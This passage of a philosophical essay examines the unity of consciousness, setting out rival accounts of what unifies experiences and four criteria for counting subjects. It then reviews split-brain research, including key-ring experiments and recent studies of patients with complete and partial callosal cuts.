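If disunity were this common, it would be poor evidence of a second subject. A defender of the unity thesis would have to say that a daydreaming driver is several subjects, who perhaps merge whenever he reflects on his experience. It would be more natural to give up the thesis and say that one subject often has experiences that are not fully unified.

### Whether unity has a feeling of its own

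Schwitzgebel accepts that having experiences together differs from having them apart, and doubts only that we can always tell which we are doing. A more sceptical position is that the unity of a subject's experiences has no phenomenology of its own. When someone sees a red square, the redness and the squareness appear to belong to one object, and when she sees a car beside a tree, they appear in one space. Both kinds of unity make a difference to what she perceives. On the sceptical position, the fact that her melancholy and her view of the car belong to one subject adds nothing to what her experience is like. They belong together because both are available to the same systems for speech, reasoning and action, so subject unity is a kind of access unity.

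Someone who takes this position has to explain Sperling's experiment, in which people could report any one row of letters but not all of them. She could compare the participants to a man standing between a door and a window that are too far apart to open at once. He can still open either one, even though he cannot open both together. Likewise, the participants' experiences of the rows could all be available for report, although no one had time to report them all. This reply relies on the Encyclopedia's looser definition of access unity, because it does not show that the conjunction of the contents was available.

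The position makes unity much easier to study, because tests of report and control would then be tests of unity. Its weakness is that it leaves out something many people think they notice. Mary's melancholy and the song seem to her to occur together, and this seems to be more than a fact about what she could report.

Hill holds that "unity" covers several relations, any one of which is enough to unify two experiences. This view, which the Encyclopedia calls the multiple relations theory, also avoids the need for a single feeling of unity. The relations include access unity, representational unity, being open to a single act of introspection, and competing for attention, as when watching the protesters distracts Mary from the song.

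If he is right, it may be a mistake to ask simply whether a patient's experiences are unified. They might compete for attention even though the patient cannot report them together, so failing a test of joint report does not show that they are disunified. An investigator would have to show that all of the relations were missing before concluding that she had separate streams.

### Whether disunity is conceivable

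The second premise is that we cannot conceive of a subject with phenomenally disunified experiences. Bayne and Chalmers think it difficult or impossible to imagine someone having two experiences without there being something it is like to have both, and they sense something incoherent in the idea. But they point out that some possible situations are probably beyond any human's imagination.

Failing to imagine disunified experiences from the inside is weak evidence that disunity is impossible, because the attempt would fail even if disunity were possible. To imagine an experience from the inside, a person has to put herself in a conscious state that resembles it. Suppose she tries to imagine feeling a pain and hearing a trumpet at the same time, but not together. If she imagines both at once, she has the imagined pain and the imagined sound together. If she imagines one after the other, she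 has not imagined two simultaneous experiences.

The sense of incoherence would be better evidence. In *Phenomenal Unity*, Bayne draws on James van Cleve's distinction between seeming to see that something is impossible and merely failing to see that it is possible. Square circles are inconceivable in the first, stronger sense. An unresolved mathematical conjecture may be inconceivable only in the weaker sense, since someone may fail to see that it is possible without seeing any contradiction in it. Bayne finds partial unity inconceivable only in the weaker sense, because he doubts that anyone can tell by introspection whether a feature belongs to the nature of consciousness or only to the way her own mind happens to work. This reason applies to other kinds of disunity too.

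The apparent incoherence may also depend on what "subject" means. If a subject is by definition the owner of a single stream of consciousness, then a subject with two streams is a contradiction, but we can't learn anything about animals or brains from it. If a subject is an animal, it isn't obviously contradictory for one subject to have two streams.

### Why counterexamples are hard to establish

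A counterexample to the unity thesis needs evidence that a subject has two experiences and evidence that they are disunified. In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, Bayne counts a person's own report among the best evidence that she has an experience. But if she reports both experiences in one sentence, her report is also evidence that they are unified. The case for disunity therefore has to rest partly on evidence other than joint reports.

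Bayne accepts that purposeful action can be evidence of experience. Researchers trained monkeys to press bars when they saw particular images and then showed a different image to each eye. People who view such displays experience the two images alternately, and the monkeys' presses closely matched human responses. Bayne doubts that the monkeys were reporting anything, but he regards their actions as very good evidence that they had alternating experiences too.

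A person whose actions conflict is harder to interpret. In unpublished experiments that Bayne describes, Cummings showed people rows of five letters in rapid succession and asked them to press one key if a target letter such as "J" was present and another if it was not, responding as fast as possible. When the target appeared in a position where people normally failed to notice it under this method, they tended to press the correct key and then, a moment later, apologize for making a mistake. Perhaps they saw the letter briefly and forgot it, or perhaps unconscious processing guided their fingers. Neither explanation involves two simultaneous experiences, so the conflict is not yet a counterexample to the thesis.

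Split-brain patients are the standard proposed counterexample to the unity thesis, but a defender can accept either Bayne and Chalmers's early account of them or Bayne's later one, since on both accounts the patient has a single stream of consciousness. Philosophers who think that each patient is two subjects can also accept the thesis, provided that each subject's experiences are unified.

This flexibility makes the third premise true but limits what the premise can support. Masrour observes that much of Bayne's book shows only that the clinical evidence is compatible with the thesis, which is not a positive reason to believe it. He adds that if unity depends on a contingent condition of the brain, we should want to know why brain damage could not destroy it.

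### What makes experiences unified

Philosophers who agree that Mary's experiences are unified may still disagree about what unifies them. The Encyclopedia compares this to explaining why two people are relatives. They might count as relatives because both belong to the Jackson family, or because a chain of parents and children connects them. The first explanation starts from a whole and the second from relations between individuals. Bayne starts from a whole, since he thinks experiences are unified because they are parts of one experience.

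Critics object that this explanation is not very informative. On some theories of parts and wholes, any two things compose a further thing, so a stranger's headache and your hearing of a trumpet are parts of some whole. Bayne can reply that this whole is not an experience. But we may need to know when two experiences are phenomenally unified before we can know when they form a further experience. Masrour therefore asks why Bayne doesn't reverse the explanation and say that experiences form a whole because they are unified.

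Barry Dainton holds that experiences are unified because they are co-conscious, a relation he thinks cannot be explained in more basic terms. This avoids the question of when experiences form a whole, but Hill objects that we should accept an unexplained relation only if it does better than the alternatives, and that it is unclear whether Dainton's does. The objection is reasonable, though it would lose its force if every attempt to analyse unity failed.

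Tye, who allows Mary only one experience, holds that unity relates the things she experiences. If she hears a loud sound while touching something smooth and tasting something sweet, the three qualities are unified because they all enter into one content. His main argument against a relation between experiences is a regress, which goes as follows:

1. Suppose that phenomenal unity is a relation between Mary's sight of the protesters and her hearing of the song.
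2. Mary must experience this relation, since otherwise there would be nothing it is like for her sight and hearing to be unified.
3. If she experiences it, it has a phenomenal character of its own.
4. That character must itself be unified with the sight and the hearing, which requires a second unity relation.
5. Mary must experience the second relation too, which requires a third, and so on without end.

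Tye concludes that unity is not a relation between experiences. Bayne considers the idea that the experience of unity binds itself to the other experiences, but sees no reason why one kind of experience should have this power. He also rejects the suggestion that a subject experiences the unity relation even though the relation has no experiential character of its own.

Bayne answers that step 2 is false. Unity is a way of having experiences. It affects what it is like to be Mary, but it need not be one of the things she experiences. Similarly, two notes sound different when played together than when played apart, but their being together is not a third note. Bayne adds that if the regress worked, a similar one would threaten Tye's theory, since Tye also has to explain the difference between experiencing several qualities in one content and experiencing them separately.

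Tye's other argument is that people who try to attend to their experiences find only what the experiences are of, such as the colour of a book. If introspection never reveals experiences, it cannot reveal a relation between them. Bayne replies that introspection reveals more than content, because people can tell whether they are judging or hoping that it is sunny, although both thoughts have the same content. He also argues that the contents could not occur together in Mary's consciousness unless the experiences with those contents were themselves unified.

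The Encyclopedia suggests that even if Tye is right that Mary has only one experience, philosophers could restate many of the rival accounts as explanations of what relates that experience's visual and auditory slices.

### Masrour's connectivity view

Masrour tries to explain unity by the relations people experience between things in the world. For example, people hear a plate shatter as they see it hit the floor, see one billiard ball make another move, and hear a noise as coming from an engine. He calls two experiences "bound" when an experience of such a relation connects them. If Mary hears the song as coming from the dashboard, her experience of hearing the song is bound to her experience of seeing the dashboard.

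Two experiences can also be connected indirectly. Mary may experience no particular relation between the warmth of the wheel and the protesters. But if she feels the warm wheel as just in front of the dashboard, and sees the protesters beyond the dashboard, a chain of bound experiences joins the two. Masrour calls this chain a "unity path", and holds that a set of experiences is unified because they all belong to one such path.

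Masrour compares this with a dispute about space. On the view he associates with Newton, two points are in one space because they are parts of a single thing, space itself. On the view he associates with Leibniz, they are in one space because there is a definite distance between them. Masrour claims that his account explains unity by something sufficiently different from unity, which critics say Bayne's account fails to do.

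The two accounts can give different answers about the same experiences. Bayne describes hearing a rumba while watching a bartender mix a drink. The listener may hear the music as coming from behind the bartender, but Bayne thinks the unity of the two experiences is something more than this spatial relation. He could therefore allow that they were unified even if no chain of experienced relations joined them, whereas Masrour could not. If Masrour is right, a person's inability to experience any relation between two pictures would be evidence of disunity, although an investigator would also have to rule out an indirect connection. Masrour's unity paths can also be joined end to end, so his view seems to leave no room for partial unity.

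Moods are hard for the connectivity view to accommodate. Mary's melancholy does not seem to be to the left of anything or to make anything move. Masrour could say that she experiences it as occurring while the song plays. But then he would need to show that people experience such relations between all their unified experiences, rather than just having the experiences at the same time.

### Unity without subjects

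In his later work, Masrour argues that the unity thesis is a poor way to express the idea that consciousness is by nature unified. Whether the thesis is true depends on what a subject is. Many philosophers deny the thesis when "subject" means an animal, or a being that can have beliefs and desires, but do not conclude that unity is no part of the nature of consciousness. Masrour therefore looks for a direct link between consciousness and unity that does not mention subjects, an approach he calls Purism.

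He proposes that, necessarily, every experience is unified with some other experience that is neither a part of it nor a whole that contains it. Without the restriction on parts and wholes, a complex experience would meet the requirement just by being unified with its own parts. The proposal implies that no experience can occur alone, so a creature whose only experience at some moment was a simple pain would refute it. Bayne and Chalmers, by contrast, leave open whether a subject could have only one conscious state.

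A body with two separate streams would satisfy Masrour's proposal, whether the streams belonged to one subject or two, as long as every experience was unified with another in the same stream. So even if consciousness is by nature unified in Masrour's sense, a second stream is evidence of a second subject only if we have some further reason to think that one subject cannot have two streams.

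## Four ways to count subjects

Whether two streams of consciousness in one body mean two subjects depends on what makes something one subject. Bayne notes in *The Phenomenal Field* that philosophers have identified subjects with souls, brains, parts of brains, networks of mental states and whole organisms. Investigators can count souls only by first counting something else, so four other criteria are more usable: one subject per organism, per stream of consciousness, per integrated cognitive system or per rational point of view. A healthy adult presumably counts as one subject by all four criteria, so only in unusual cases can their counts differ.

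### One subject per organism

On the organism criterion, two experiences belong to one subject if and only if they occur in the same living animal. Bayne counts this way when he assesses the unity thesis, mainly because any other conception of the subject would, he writes, "enormously complicate" the task. In the last chapter of his book, he argues instead that the self is a virtual entity, because he thinks prominent accounts of the self fail to explain its essential link with the unity of consciousness.

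Animalists, who hold that each of us is an animal, have a stronger reason to count organisms. The animal in your chair seems to think your thoughts, so if you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair. Organisms are also usually easy to count, since we can do it without knowing anything about their experiences.

However, animalism alone does not tell us how to count every possible subject. In a review of *The Bounds of Agency*, Bayne (2000) points out that animalists usually treat "person" as a word like "baker" or "student", which may apply to something for only part of its existence. They hold that you are an animal and that being a person is not essential to you, but they can accept that a machine might also be a person. An animalist who accepts this needs another way to count subjects that are not animals.

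Dainton's example of cell replacement is a hard case for the organism criterion. In the example, a non-biological device of similar size replaces each of your cells and does its work, and you remain conscious throughout. According to the review of *The Phenomenal Self* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Dainton concludes that you would survive but would no longer be an animal. There would then be one subject and no organism. An animalist could reply that you would cease to exist and a conscious machine would take your place. But that machine would be a subject, so the criterion would still give the wrong number. To defend the criterion, the animalist would have to deny that the machine had any experiences.

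### One subject per stream of consciousness

On the stream criterion, two simultaneous experiences belong to one subject if and only if they are phenomenally unified. In the simple version that Bayne attributes to John Locke, a person is a stream of consciousness, and her mental states are exactly those that are part of it. Dainton's *The Phenomenal Self* (2008) develops a more complicated theory from the same starting point.

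Dainton's main argument is that we can easily imagine surviving drastic psychological changes as long as our stream of consciousness continues. Suppose a man lies listening to the rain for an hour. He gradually loses his memories, his French and his fondness for his brother, but he never stops hearing the rain. We naturally think he is the same man at the end as at the beginning. If so, he can survive without keeping his memories or his character. Dainton also imagines an exact replica of someone, with the same memories and character but no continuity of experience with the original. Dainton thinks that continuity of experience is the better guide to survival.

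The stream criterion also avoids an obvious circularity. Dainton describes the unity of experiences without mentioning a subject, so he can use that unity to decide which experiences have the same subject.

Dreamless sleep is a hard case, because a sleeper has no stream of consciousness but has not ceased to exist. Dainton solves this by identifying a subject with a system of capacities for experience. Two capacities belong to one subject if they can contribute to a unified stream. For example, if someone dropped a tray on a sleeping man's foot, he might wake and experience the crash and the pain together. His capacities to hear and to feel pain therefore belong to one subject even while he is unconscious.

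The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to Dainton's account that many people may have the same range of potential experiences. If twins with exactly similar capacities fall asleep in the same room, there are two streams in the morning, and the range of capacities does not settle which morning stream continues which stream from the night before. The causal history of each brain would settle it, but the reviewer says that Dainton explicitly rules out causal connections across gaps in consciousness. This objection threatens Dainton's account of which subject is which more than his count of subjects. One twin's hearing and the other's pain cannot contribute to a single stream, so there are two subjects all night.

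The reviewer also complains that Dainton leaves action and motivation out of the self. Dainton accepts that there may be conscious selves too mentally simple to reason or form intentions. This is an advantage for anyone who thinks that a subject is whatever has experiences, since a simple animal may feel pain without being able to plan. But it also means that we may not be able to tell from a body's behavior how many subjects there are.

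### One subject per integrated cognitive system

Behaviour is more informative on Sydney Shoemaker's functionalist view. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its typical causes and effects. Most mental states have their effects only in combination. If a woman believes that the last train leaves at eleven and wants to sleep at home, she will go to the station. If she has the belief and a stranger has the desire, the two states will not combine to cause anyone to go there. Shoemaker holds that states belong to one subject because they are disposed to produce effects jointly. We therefore count subjects by counting systems whose states jointly cause reasoning and action.

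This criterion fits how people explain one another's behaviour, since they ask what someone believed and wanted, and assume that the beliefs and desires worked together. It also gives a plausible answer about cell replacement. If the devices did exactly what the cells had done, the same states would keep combining in the same ways, and there would be one subject throughout.

The definition can look circular, because it explains a belief by what the belief does alongside the same subject's desires, and then explains the subject by its beliefs and desires. A functionalist can reply that we should define the subject and its states together. There is then one subject for each network of states that are related to one another as beliefs, desires and perceptions are.

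It is harder to say how much integration is enough. Suppose two translators work on a novel together by telephone. When one realizes that a character is lying, the other changes a sentence, so their beliefs jointly cause what appears on the page. But nobody would count them as one subject. Shoemaker's defender can say that states within one subject affect each other directly, while the translators have to speak and listen. She then has to explain what makes a connection direct, and how to count subjects in a system that has some direct connections and lacks others.

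Shoemaker also describes the unity of consciousness as partly a matter of a person's beliefs forming a unified conception of the world. In *The Phenomenal Field*, Bayne accepts this as one notion of unity but thinks it is at most an ideal. He denies that every subject must meet it, because a subject's conscious states may have very little integration. A defender of the cognitive criterion therefore needs a standard low enough that a delirious patient counts as one subject, but high enough that the translators together do not.

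### One subject per rational point of view

Rovane, in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), counts persons by their commitment to overall rational unity. A rational point of view is a set of thoughts that someone ought to take into account together when deciding what to do. If a woman has promised to visit her father on Sunday and has also agreed to work that day, she ought to resolve the conflict, but she has no such obligation to resolve every conflict between her plans and her neighbour's. She can be committed to rational unity without achieving it.

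On this criterion, there can be more or fewer persons than human beings. One human being contains several persons if parts of that human being pursue separate projects and each part is committed to its own rational unity. Several human beings can also form one group person. Suppose three vets have to decide whether their surgery should open at night. If they vote, each may have a different reason, and the surgery as a whole may have none. If they instead pool everything relevant and work out what it all supports, they are reasoning from one point of view, and a client can ask for the surgery's reasons and dispute them. On Rovane's view, this part of the vets' thinking belongs to the group person.

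Her argument starts from ethics. Persons have a special moral status, and treating something as a person means respecting it as a rational agent, for example by giving it reasons instead of just forcing it to comply. Only something with a point of view from which it can weigh those reasons can be treated this way, so we should count persons by counting such points of view.

Bayne agrees that a person is something capable of these relations, but he doubts that Rovane's argument shows which beings deserve moral concern. He takes the argument to assume that this depends on whether things matter to a being. But something can matter to a being because it affects the being's experience or because it affects its rational intentions. Kicking a dog matters to the dog in the first way and probably not in the second. Bayne thinks no uncontroversial ethical principle favours one sense of "matter" over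 the other.

He also finds Rovane's account of ownership circular. A thought is mine if I ought to take it into account, but whether I ought to seems to depend on whether it is mine. One possible answer is that a project determines which thoughts have to be considered together. Someone who wants to build a boat has to consider the price of timber, the weather and her bad back together, whoever these thoughts belong to. On this answer, nobody has to own the project beforehand, because the commitment to carry it out creates the person. This avoids the circle, but it makes the number of persons depend partly on what human beings undertake to do.

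Bayne objects that on Rovane's account, an experience with no bearing on any decision would belong to nobody. A tune running through someone's head, for example, is usually irrelevant to what she ought to do. The objection is serious if we want to count subjects, because every experience needs a subject, but less serious if we want to count only beings that can reason and make promises.

Rovane also accepts that a person can be conscious of a mental state that is not her own. Bayne doubts this, particularly for sensations. People with schizophrenia sometimes report having thoughts that are not their own, but he knows of no one who reports feeling someone else's pain. Even when people say a thought is not theirs, they may mean only that they did not produce it. Similarly, if Jane lifts my arm, I might say that the movement was not mine without denying that the arm is mine.

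### An example with one body and two streams

Suppose Ruth has one body and two streams of consciousness. One stream contains the sight of her kitchen and the sound of a telephone. The other contains the feeling of warm water on her hands and the smell of soap. No experience belongs to both streams, but both draw on and add to the same long-term memories. Ruth also has one life plan, which is to qualify as a nurse and move closer to her sister.

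| What we count | Number in Ruth's case | What the description leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms | One | Nothing |
| Streams of consciousness | Two | The number during dreamless sleep |
| Integrated cognitive systems | No answer yet | Whether the two streams guide action jointly |
| Rational points of view | Probably one | Whether all of Ruth's reasons are weighed together |

Ruth would be one organism even if she had ten streams of consciousness or none. She has two streams even though she has only one set of memories, because shared memories do not phenomenally unify simultaneous experiences.

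While Ruth sleeps without dreaming, there are no streams to count, so we need something like Dainton's capacities. If nothing could bring the sound of the telephone and the feeling of the water into one stream, her capacities form two systems, and there are two subjects even while she sleeps. But suppose the streams are separate only because of a drug that will wear off by morning. The drug prevents her capacities from contributing to one stream tonight, but they will do so tomorrow. Dainton's criterion then gives a definite number of subjects only if we specify whether capacities that "can" contribute to one stream must be able to do so now or only after the drug wears off.

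One way to count subjects is to count cognitive systems. If Ruth's hands are wet when the telephone rings, and the sound and the feeling of wetness together lead her to dry them before she answers, that is evidence of one system. If the sound and the feeling each guide separate movements, and affect each other only later through memory, there may be two systems. Sharing a store of memories would not make them one system, just as two clerks who share a filing cabinet are still two clerks. If Ruth combines the sound and the feeling only sometimes, this method may not give a definite number.

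Ruth's plan of life suggests that she has one rational point of view, because all her reasons for and against becoming a nurse need to be weighed together. But a married couple can share a plan to retire to the coast and still be two persons. The difference is in how conflicts are treated. If one stream contains a reason against nursing and the other a reason in favour, one person would need to resolve the inconsistency, while two people could leave their disagreement unresolved. The smell of soap may be irrelevant to both reasons, in which case we cannot use this criterion to decide whose experience it is.

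### The dilemma for the unity thesis

If we count subjects by streams, Ruth's case does not threaten the unity thesis, because her body contains two subjects and the experiences of each are unified. But no case could threaten the thesis, because we have defined a subject as something whose simultaneous experiences are unified. The thesis also cannot help us count subjects. To infer from it that Ruth has one stream, we would first need to know that she is one subject, and we could find that out only by counting her streams.

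If we count by organisms, the thesis is substantive, and Ruth is a counterexample if she is possible, because she is one subject with two simultaneous experiences that are not phenomenally unified. When we count this way, we cannot infer a second subject from a second stream.

Schechter (2013), in *The Unity of Consciousness: Subjects and Objectivity*, criticizes Bayne by presenting a related choice. If philosophers identify a subject with something whose consciousness is necessarily unified, they cannot give an account of the objective structure of consciousness. If they identify it with an animal, they give up the conceptual connection between being a subject and having a single phenomenal perspective. This second option conflicts with our ordinary assumption that there is one answer to the question of what it is like to be someone at a given moment, because there would be no single answer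 for Ruth.

*On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* holds that the thesis is true by definition. One reply is to accept this, since a definition can still be useful by telling investigators what to look for. But they would then be counting subjects solely from the evidence about phenomenal unity, and the thesis would add nothing to that evidence.

Bayne instead counts organisms and treats the necessity as merely biological, so an imaginary woman cannot refute his version of the thesis. If this generalization about human beings were well supported, it would also give us some reason to expect a single stream in a new patient. However, it could not settle a disputed case by itself, because the patient might be the first exception.

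A further option is to count integrated cognitive systems, independently of streams or organisms. The unity thesis then becomes the claim that no such system can have two streams at once, which is neither trivial nor obviously true. Ruth would be a counterexample if her two streams jointly guided action, but not if each belonged to a separate system. One can also use more than one count. *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (Schechter 2018) argues that a split-brain patient is two thinkers but one person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whether such a patient refutes the thesis then depends on whether the thesis is about thinkers or persons.

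Masrour proposes stating the unity of consciousness without mentioning subjects. This avoids the dilemma but does not settle how many subjects there are in Ruth's body.

### Do the criteria compete?

Some of the disagreement arises because the views answer different questions. Animalists ask what kind of thing we are and what it takes for us to go on existing. Rovane asks who can take part in relations between rational agents. Bayne therefore thinks it misleading to treat the two views as rivals. Someone could consistently say that Ruth is one animal and one person with two streams of consciousness. The word "subject" also has a neutral use. In reports of experiments it often means only a participant, and Schechter uses "split-brain subject" in this sense.

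Recent work on language models also separates these questions. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which parts or processes of a language model system, if any, we should count as minds. One criterion they consider attributes a mind wherever a coherent set of beliefs and desires best explains and predicts behaviour. A complete change in a model's character during a conversation may favour counting two minds in succession, although they also take seriously the view that one mind has changed. Their question is not limited to conscious subjects, and they suggest that one system might host "minds of multiple kinds".

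The criteria conflict when philosophers use them to say who has a particular experience. Suppose the water scalds Ruth's hands, and one stream contains the pain while the other contains the sound of the telephone. On the organism criterion, the subject who hears the telephone is also in pain, but on the stream criterion only a different subject is. If a subject is whatever has experiences, these answers cannot both be right.

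This dispute may be about more than words, because the number of subjects could affect what Ruth should fear, even if both sides agree about which experiences occur and which of them are unified. Suppose a doctor warns whoever hears the telephone that tomorrow there will be terrible pain in the other stream and none in hers. If there is one subject, she has reason to dread the pain as her own, but if there are two, she has reason to pity someone else. The streams' shared plan to become a nurse gives her a reason to prevent the pain in either case, but it doesn't settle whether she will feel it.

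## Split-brain patients: one stream of consciousness or two

Surgeons first cut the corpus callosum of epileptic patients in the late 1930s. Seizures usually begin in one hemisphere, and the surgeons hoped that stopping them from spreading to the other might let patients stay conscious and not collapse. Schechter recounts that the neurologist Andrew Akelaitis examined the first patients and found hardly any change, probably in part because the surgeon had not cut the whole structure. In 1949 a neurophysiologist joked that the corpus callosum's only demonstrated function was to spread seizures from one side of the brain to the other.

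A new series of operations began in 1962, and the neuroscientists Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga devised tests that gave information to only one hemisphere at a time. With these tests, they found what Akelaitis had missed. Some surgeons cut several smaller tracts as well as the corpus callosum, but both versions of the operation leave many connections below the cortex intact.

### The key-ring experiment

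Visual information from the left of the point where a person is looking goes first to the right hemisphere, and information from the right goes first to the left hemisphere. This is true for each eye. Each hemisphere also mainly controls, and receives sensation from, the hand on the opposite side. In most people the left hemisphere produces speech. An intact corpus callosum passes all this information between the hemispheres so quickly that people don't notice the division.

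In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, Bayne uses the word "key-ring" to illustrate the standard experiment:

1. The patient looks at a point in the middle of a screen.
2. The experimenter flashes the word, with "key" to the left of the point and "ring" to the right, too briefly for the patient to move her eyes.
3. When the experimenter asks what she saw, she says "ring".
4. When she chooses a picture with her left hand, she may pick out a key and ignore pictures of a ring and a key-ring.

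The word "key" is available for choosing with the left hand, and "ring" for speech. Nothing the patient says or does draws on both words, so the states that represent them are not access-unified. She also gives no sign of having combined the words, so the states are not representationally unified either.

Touch gives similar results. In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the psychologist Michael Miller describes putting a comb into the left hand of a patient whose eyes are closed. The patient cannot say what it is, but when told to use the object, he combs his hair with it.

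*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient, Joe, who played a guessing game with himself. Experimenters flashed a digit on his left. Joe guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether he should guess higher or lower, until he said the right number. This looks like a conversation between two agents, but the review offers a more mundane explanation, that Joe knew the digit all along and the game helped him find the word for it.

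### Whether the right hemisphere is conscious

The puzzle about unity arises only if the patient experiences both words. Some early researchers, including the neurophysiologist John Eccles, held that the right hemisphere guides the left hand without any experience. One reason they gave was that only the left hemisphere can speak. Bayne answers that infants and people who have lost their language to brain damage are conscious, and that in some split-brain patients the right hemisphere can produce a little speech.

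A better reason to doubt that the right hemisphere is conscious is that healthy people also do a good deal unconsciously, such as adjusting their grip while reaching for a cup. But the right hemisphere does much more than this. Sperry and his colleagues tested patients whose speech was in the left hemisphere and found that the right hemisphere could identify items roughly as well as the left, with comparable emotional reactions. Experiments of this kind can't prove that the right hemisphere has experiences, but anyone who rejects the evidence will find it hard to say why similar behavior in a monkey or a small child should count as evidence of consciousness.

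### What stays integrated

The operation divides some abilities and leaves others whole. Most patients cannot say whether a shape on the left matches a shape on the right, but many of the same patients can do the following, according to de Haan and colleagues:

- They can tell whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended or would run parallel.
- When one dot appears on the left and then another on the right, they can tell whether the dots seemed to move.
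- They can report that something has appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field.

The last of these abilities suggests that some patients in the early experiments who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw.

Emotion depends partly on structures the surgeon leaves connected, and the hemispheres seem to share much of their attention. For example, a hard task for one hemisphere interferes with what the other is doing. Patients also have a single cycle of sleep and waking, unlike dolphins, whose hemispheres can sleep one at a time.

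Individual patients differ in ways that do not fit a clean division. Bayne describes one, N.G., who could match a pattern she felt with her left hand to one she saw on the right, but could not match a pattern she felt with her right hand to one she saw on the left. She could also integrate some information across the visual field but could not name things on the left. Another patient, L.B., could name things on the left but could not integrate the two sides.

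Outside the laboratory, patients seem to act as one person, and they say they feel unchanged. This is relevant evidence, though nobody has systematically observed how they behave at home. There are also early reports of conflict, including Akelaitis's description of patients who wanted to do one thing and found themselves doing another.

### A dispute about recent patients

On the textbook account, a patient can respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or in speech. Pinto and colleagues (2017) challenged this account. De Haan and colleagues report that the patients detected and located things across the whole visual field, whether they responded with the left hand, the right hand or in speech. One patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left, and matched pictures to words much better when they appeared on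 the right. How he responded made no difference. Yet the patients could not compare a picture on one side with a picture on the other.

Pinto's group concluded that perception was divided but consciousness was not. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), de Haan reports similar results from two patients with complete cuts. De Haan also had both patients rate their confidence to check whether they were aware of what they responded to. Which hand they used, or whether they answered in speech, still made no difference on the trials where they were most confident. If they had been guessing, as people with blindsight do, they should seldom have felt sure.

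However, these patients' confidence is not always a good guide. *Visual integration across fixation* describes two experiments with a patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching two things across the midline but felt very confident that he had done well. He could combine information from the two sides when the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time, which the researchers interpret as slow, conscious integration. But two people who each hold half a map can also work out a route step by step, so DDC's success does not show that anyone experienced both sides together.

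Three proposed mechanisms could explain how a patient with no corpus callosum can answer with the "wrong" hand or name something on the left. Information may cross through structures below the cortex. Each hemisphere may have some control of the arm on its own side. Or one hemisphere may cue the other, perhaps with an eye or face movement too slight for an observer to notice. Patients often have years to learn such cues before anyone tests them. Only the first mechanism passes information directly between the hemispheres, and even that would not settle how much of the information is conscious.

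Bayne, Schechter, Pinto and nine colleagues agreed in their 2020 review that the evidence was insufficient to decide whether consciousness is split, and added that the question might not have a yes-or-no answer. By "unified" they meant that the brain contains only one first-person perspective, which is different from phenomenal unity. They noted that a single agent might experience badly integrated information, as when a film's sound is out of sync with its picture. Someone watching such a film still experiences the sound and picture together, so her experience is phenomenally unified even though they don't match.

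Results from a newer group of patients, from Bielefeld in Germany, fit the textbook account more closely. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut (NR, TJ and LJ) and one man (BT) who still had about a centimetre of it. Some trials kept the stimulus and the response within one hemisphere, and others required the hemispheres to share information. The table gives the number of correct trials on two of the tests.

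| Test | NR | TJ | LJ | BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 4 of 4 |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 4 of 4 |
| Show on the same hand where a touch fell | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 | 10 of 10 |
| Show on the other hand where a touch fell | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 | 10 of 10 |

TJ's results for touch are the most convincing because there are many trials and the test needs no speech. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she insisted she felt nothing, although she could accurately locate touches within that hand. She also failed to arrange coloured blocks into a simple pattern with her right hand and said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly.

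Most of the other results rest on only a few trials. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which the researchers count as a failure because it was not significantly better than chance. With so few trials, a real but imperfect ability could easily produce the same score. The visual test also required spoken answers, so it could not establish whether the left hand would respond to things on the right, as Pinto's group claimed. Miller reported at the 2026 symposium that some of the Bielefeld patients had since taken a version of Pinto's task with eye tracking and had shown no sign of a control system shared by the hemispheres.

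Time since surgery may explain part of the disagreement. The three patients with complete cuts were tested only 6, 26 and 34 months after their operations. If patients slowly learn to cue themselves, or find other routes for information, those tested many years later will seem more unified. Differences in handedness and in how much language the right hemisphere has may matter too.

### What partial cuts can tell us

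BT's surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum, but stopped when a nearby artery became congested, leaving fibres at the very back intact. Visual information is thought to cross there, so the researchers expected BT's hemispheres to share what he saw but not what he touched. But he showed no disconnection in any domain they tested.

In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Santander, Bekir and colleagues looked for the same pattern in brain activity. They scanned six patients at rest and compared them with 100 healthy adults, according to *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025). Four patients had complete cuts. Of the two with partial cuts, one had about 62 percent of the corpus callosum left, and BT had about 10 percent. Activity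 in these two patients' hemispheres rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people, but this coordination was greatly reduced in the four patients with complete cuts.

The function was preserved only after partial cuts. This shows that a few fibres can do what many normally do, at least six years after surgery, but it does not support the idea that a completely divided brain stays unified. If anything, the complete cuts produced the losses that the traditional account predicts.

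Coordinated activity also does not establish that two regions are exchanging information. *Splitting the brain* (Santander, Simonson and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on five of the patients, found that visual areas in the two hemispheres seemed coupled when patients had their eyes open but not when they were closed. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) then showed films to eight patients, six of them with complete cuts. Watching the films increased the apparent coupling well beyond the sensory areas. Two strangers watching the same film would also show some matching activity, because they see the same things at the same time.

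At the 2026 symposium, the neuroscientist Christof Koch used these patients to support integrated information theory. According to the theory, the physical basis of an experience is whatever system has the greatest causal power over itself. If a surgeon cut the corpus callosum one fibre at a time, the theory implies that the patient would have one mind until, at some threshold, a single cut produced two. Koch counts BT as having one mind and patients with complete cuts as having two.

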